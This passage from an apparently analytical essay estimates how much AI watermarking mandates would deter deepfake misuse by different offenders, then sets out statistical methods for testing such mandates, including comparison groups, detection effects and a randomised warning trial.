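A ring that worries more about being traced also has more reason to switch tools, so a stronger response from people who calculate their risks would not necessarily reduce misuse further. If fear stopped half of the ring's work with marked tools and 96 per cent of that half moved elsewhere, the result would again be 0.6 per cent (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.04).

A state operation, such as a foreign intelligence agency making fake news videos, can run its own models, and its staff have little fear of arrest abroad. If 20 per cent of the work uses marked tools, the response is 2 per cent and displacement is 95 per cent, misuse falls by 0.02 per cent, which is effectively zero.

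The next table gives a plausible range in brackets for each assumption. The final column shows the results at two unlikely extremes, with all three assumptions at their least favourable or all at their most favourable.

| Offender | Use marked tools | Respond | Displaced | Net reduction | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager, non-sexual fake of a classmate | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) | 0.3 (0.05–0.4) | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 15% | 1–32% |
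| Teenager, sexual fake of a classmate | 0.3 (0.1–0.5) | 0.3 (0.05–0.4) | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 6% | 0.2–18% |
| Fraud ring | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 0.1 (0.05–0.2) | 0.8 (0.5–0.95) | 0.6% | 0.03–6% |
| State operation | 0.2 (0–0.5) | 0.02 (0–0.05) | 0.95 (0.8–1) | 0.02% | 0–0.5% |

These numbers are assumptions informed by the evidence on warnings, avoidance and displacement, but they were not measured for these groups. The gap between the teenager and the fraud ring is more reliable than either figure. But the ranges overlap, so a mandate could deter a smaller share of teenagers than of fraud rings if teenagers hardly noticed it and fraud rings were unprepared for it.

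The formula estimates the change in the number of people, and the number of fakes may fall by a smaller percentage. Fontana and colleagues traced 1,526 sexual fakes to 839 Grok users, of whom 669 appeared only once. If fear of tracing stopped 30 per cent of the one-time users and none of the others, the number of users would fall by 24 per cent but the number of fakes by only 13 per cent. That pattern is plausible because the people who changed their behaviour in South Korea, and perhaps in Sweden, were mostly occasional offenders.

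### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time within its range shows where better policy could make the most difference.

| Offender | Only the share using marked tools changes | Only the response changes | Only displacement changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager, non-sexual fake | 11–19% | 2–20% | 8–19% |
| Teenager, sexual fake | 2–11% | 1–8% | 4–8% |
| Fraud ring | 0.2–1.2% | 0.3–1.2% | 0.2–1.5% |

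For non-sexual fakes made by teenagers, deterrence depends most on how they respond to being traceable. A mandate could strengthen that response by requiring services to warn users before they imitate a real person, and schools could help by acting on the cases they trace. Making the watermark harder to remove would add little deterrence, because few teenagers try to remove it.

For sexual fakes, the estimate depends most on what share of teenagers use tools that mark their outputs. Removing nudify apps from app stores and cutting off their payments could raise that share. But mainstream services refuse many requests for sexual pictures of real people, so much of the benefit would come from those refusals rather than from fear of being traced.

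A fraud ring's response depends most on how easily it can switch tools. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make sexual deepfakes, found that uneven enforcement lets users move to less strictly moderated sites. One 4chan user reassured others in Britain that the law there did not yet cover AI pornography of celebrities. The study recommends stricter rules for payment companies, sites that host models, and file-sharing services, because offenders depend on these services whichever tool they use. Similar pressure on the services that fraudsters need might cut displacement from 80 to 50 per cent. The net reduction would then rise from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent, which is still small.

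No realistic change in these assumptions would make a state operation much easier to deter, though labels and removal could still limit how many people see its fakes.

The chain from mark to person has a different weak point, which is whether anyone checks the mark and asks the provider. The assumed chance of this is only 0.2, so raising it could increase the chance of identification up to fivefold, while a watermark that always survived would increase it by less than half. Regulators could require platforms to report illegal marked files to the provider, and require providers to search for the account that generated them. The rule would also need publicity or warnings to deter anyone.

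### How to test a mandate

A simple test would compare misuse before and after one of the European start dates, 2 August 2026 for new systems or 2 December for existing ones.

Small effects are hard to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose a country records 400 incidents a month, 40 per cent from people like the teenager with the fake recording and 60 per cent from fraud rings. If a mandate reduces incidents by 15 per cent in the first group and 0.6 per cent in the second, the expected overall reduction is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 0.6, or about 6 per cent, which is about 24 incidents a month.

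If incidents happen independently and at random, a monthly count that averages 400 has a standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies) of √400, or 20. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of √(400 + 400), or about 28. A fall of 24 is smaller than that, so comparing one month before the mandate with one month after would provide almost no evidence about its effect.

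Between the full year before the mandate and the full year after it, the expected fall is 12 × 24, or 288 incidents. The standard deviation of the difference is √(4,800 + 4,800), or about 98. The expected fall is about 2.9 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in either direction about once in 300 comparisons.

The time needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. A fall of 15 per cent would be equally clear with two months of data on each side of the mandate. The fraud ring's 0.6 per cent is a tenth of 6 per cent, so detecting it would take 100 times as many incidents. At 400 incidents a month, researchers would need a century of data before the mandate and another century after it. Failing to find an effect on fraud rings would therefore not prove that there was none.

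Real incidents also come in clusters, because one person often makes several fakes. If every offender made five, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 (√5) times as large, and the 6 per cent fall over a year would equal 1.3 standard deviations instead of 2.9. Counting offenders or victims instead of pictures would reduce this problem, but it would not remove sudden surges, such as the one that followed Elon Musk's bikini picture.

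### Choosing a fair comparison

Misuse may be growing for reasons unrelated to the mandate. If it would have grown by 30 per cent in a year and a mandate cut it by 6 per cent, the total would still rise by 22 per cent (1.30 × 0.94 = 1.22). Researchers therefore need to compare tools that started adding marks with similar tools that did not. This makes the effect harder to detect, because the second group's numbers also vary by chance. If the two groups are the same size, the 6 per cent fall over a year becomes 2.1 standard deviations instead of 2.9.

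The European Commission's list of companies that signed the Code's section for providers is a poor guide for sorting tools into the two groups, since it includes Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, and companies that did not sign must still mark their output. It would be better to test each tool, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. They found that files from Luma, a video and image generator, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal, so Luma might have served as a comparison then.

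The dates the laws took effect may not be when anything changed for users. Ali's results suggest that OpenAI began watermarking some images by 25 April 2026, more than three months before Europe's law took effect on 2 August. California's rules started the same day, so a change in misuse at that date could not be attributed to Europe's law alone. Researchers should therefore record when each tool began to add marks and when its users heard about them.

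OpenAI announced its watermark on 19 May, more than three weeks after it first appeared. Investigators could in principle have used the marks during those weeks, but the marks could not have deterred most users, who did not know about them. If misuse had fallen before the announcement, the cause would probably have been something other than deterrence. If it had fallen only afterwards, deterrence would be a more likely explanation, although three weeks is a short period to study.

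People can also react before a law takes effect. Deepfake posts on Website A rose before the House vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated their analysis of that site with an earlier start date, 16 March 2025, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The estimated increase was similar, at 763 extra posts a week instead of 737, so the result did not depend on the exact date. But they could not tell from this check which law, if either, users were reacting to.

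Displacement creates a more serious problem. The method that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used requires that the law leave the comparison group unaffected, and people who leave marked tools may go straight to unmarked ones. With the teenager's numbers, imagine 1,000 fakes, of which 700 come from marked tools and 300 from others. Fear of tracing stops 210 of the 700, but 63 of those reappear on unmarked tools:

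| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked tools | 700 | 490 | −30% |
| Unmarked tools | 300 | 363 | +21% |
| All tools | 1,000 | 853 | −15% |

A researcher who used the unmarked tools to estimate what would have happened anyway would expect misuse of the marked tools to rise by 21 per cent as well, to 847. The actual figure of 490 would look like a 42 per cent reduction, almost three times the true one. Using the total for all tools avoids this error but does not account for growth that would have happened anyway. To estimate that growth, researchers could use the same kind of misuse in a country where the marks or the warnings arrived later.

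A test should also run long enough to detect people who come back. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on two 2018 US bills against online sex trafficking. Two large sex advertising sites closed two weeks after Congress passed the bills, but within months the number of advertisements had risen significantly, and more people were visiting sites outside US jurisdiction. An evaluation that ended after a few weeks would have missed the recovery.

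### Separating less misuse from more detection

Marks help people find fakes, so recorded misuse can rise while actual misuse falls. Suppose misuse drops by 6 per cent, from 4,800 incidents a year to 4,512, while the share that is recorded grows from 20 to 30 per cent. Recorded incidents would rise by 41 per cent, from 960 to 1,354, and the mandate would appear to have failed.

Recording how each case came to light would help, much as the Danish researchers separated out crimes that police solved too quickly for DNA to have played a part. If victims and witnesses still report 20 per cent of incidents, their reports would fall from 960 to 902, matching the true 6 per cent fall in incidents. Investigators would have found the other 452 cases only because of marks. This works as long as people remain equally willing to report incidents, but publicity about a new law could easily change that.

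Counting AI labels on social media would be misleading for the same reason. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts and found that the share with labels grew among the more recent ones. On YouTube, that share jumped in the third quarter of 2026, soon after the platform introduced a new detection system. The rise could mean that people posted more AI content, that platforms got better at detecting it, or that more users labelled their own posts.

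A random sample of posts from each period, checked with the same methods, would give a fairer count. Those methods should not rely on watermarks, because the number of watermarks changes with the law. Ali tested four detectors that look for other signs of AI. When one positive result was enough, they caught 196 of 200 AI pictures but wrongly flagged 56 of 200 real photographs. When at least two positive results were required, they caught 178 and wrongly flagged only 4. One detector also predicted which model had made each picture, and was right for 117 of the 168 it detected. Such predictions could help assign unmarked fakes to a tool, although about three in ten would be wrong.

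Even a fixed method of counting misuse can miss more fakes as they improve. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no clear signs of AI in five posts that the platforms had labelled as AI. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of fakes one year and 80 per cent the next, their count will fall by 11 per cent even if misuse has not changed, which will look like deterrence. Researchers could correct the count by mixing known fakes from the latest tools into each sample, without telling the reviewers which they are, and measuring how many the reviewers miss.

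An AI service could measure the response more directly with a randomised trial. It would mark everyone's output and keep the same records on everyone, but tell only a random half that it can trace their output to their accounts. Any difference in attempted misuse between the halves would then come from the warning, since the real chance of being caught is the same for both. With 10 million users, of whom one in 1,000 would normally attempt misuse, each half would contain about 5,000 such people. If the warning deterred 6 per cent of the 5,000 who saw it, the difference would be 300 people, or about three standard deviations.

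The service should count refused requests as well as successful ones, so that its filters do not hide what users tried to do. It could show the other half an unrelated message of the same length, to separate the effect of the threat of tracing from the effect of being interrupted. The trial would still not show how many of the people who gave up went to another tool. Researchers could estimate that by asking a sample of both groups to share their browsing records, but people planning a fraud would be the least likely to agree.
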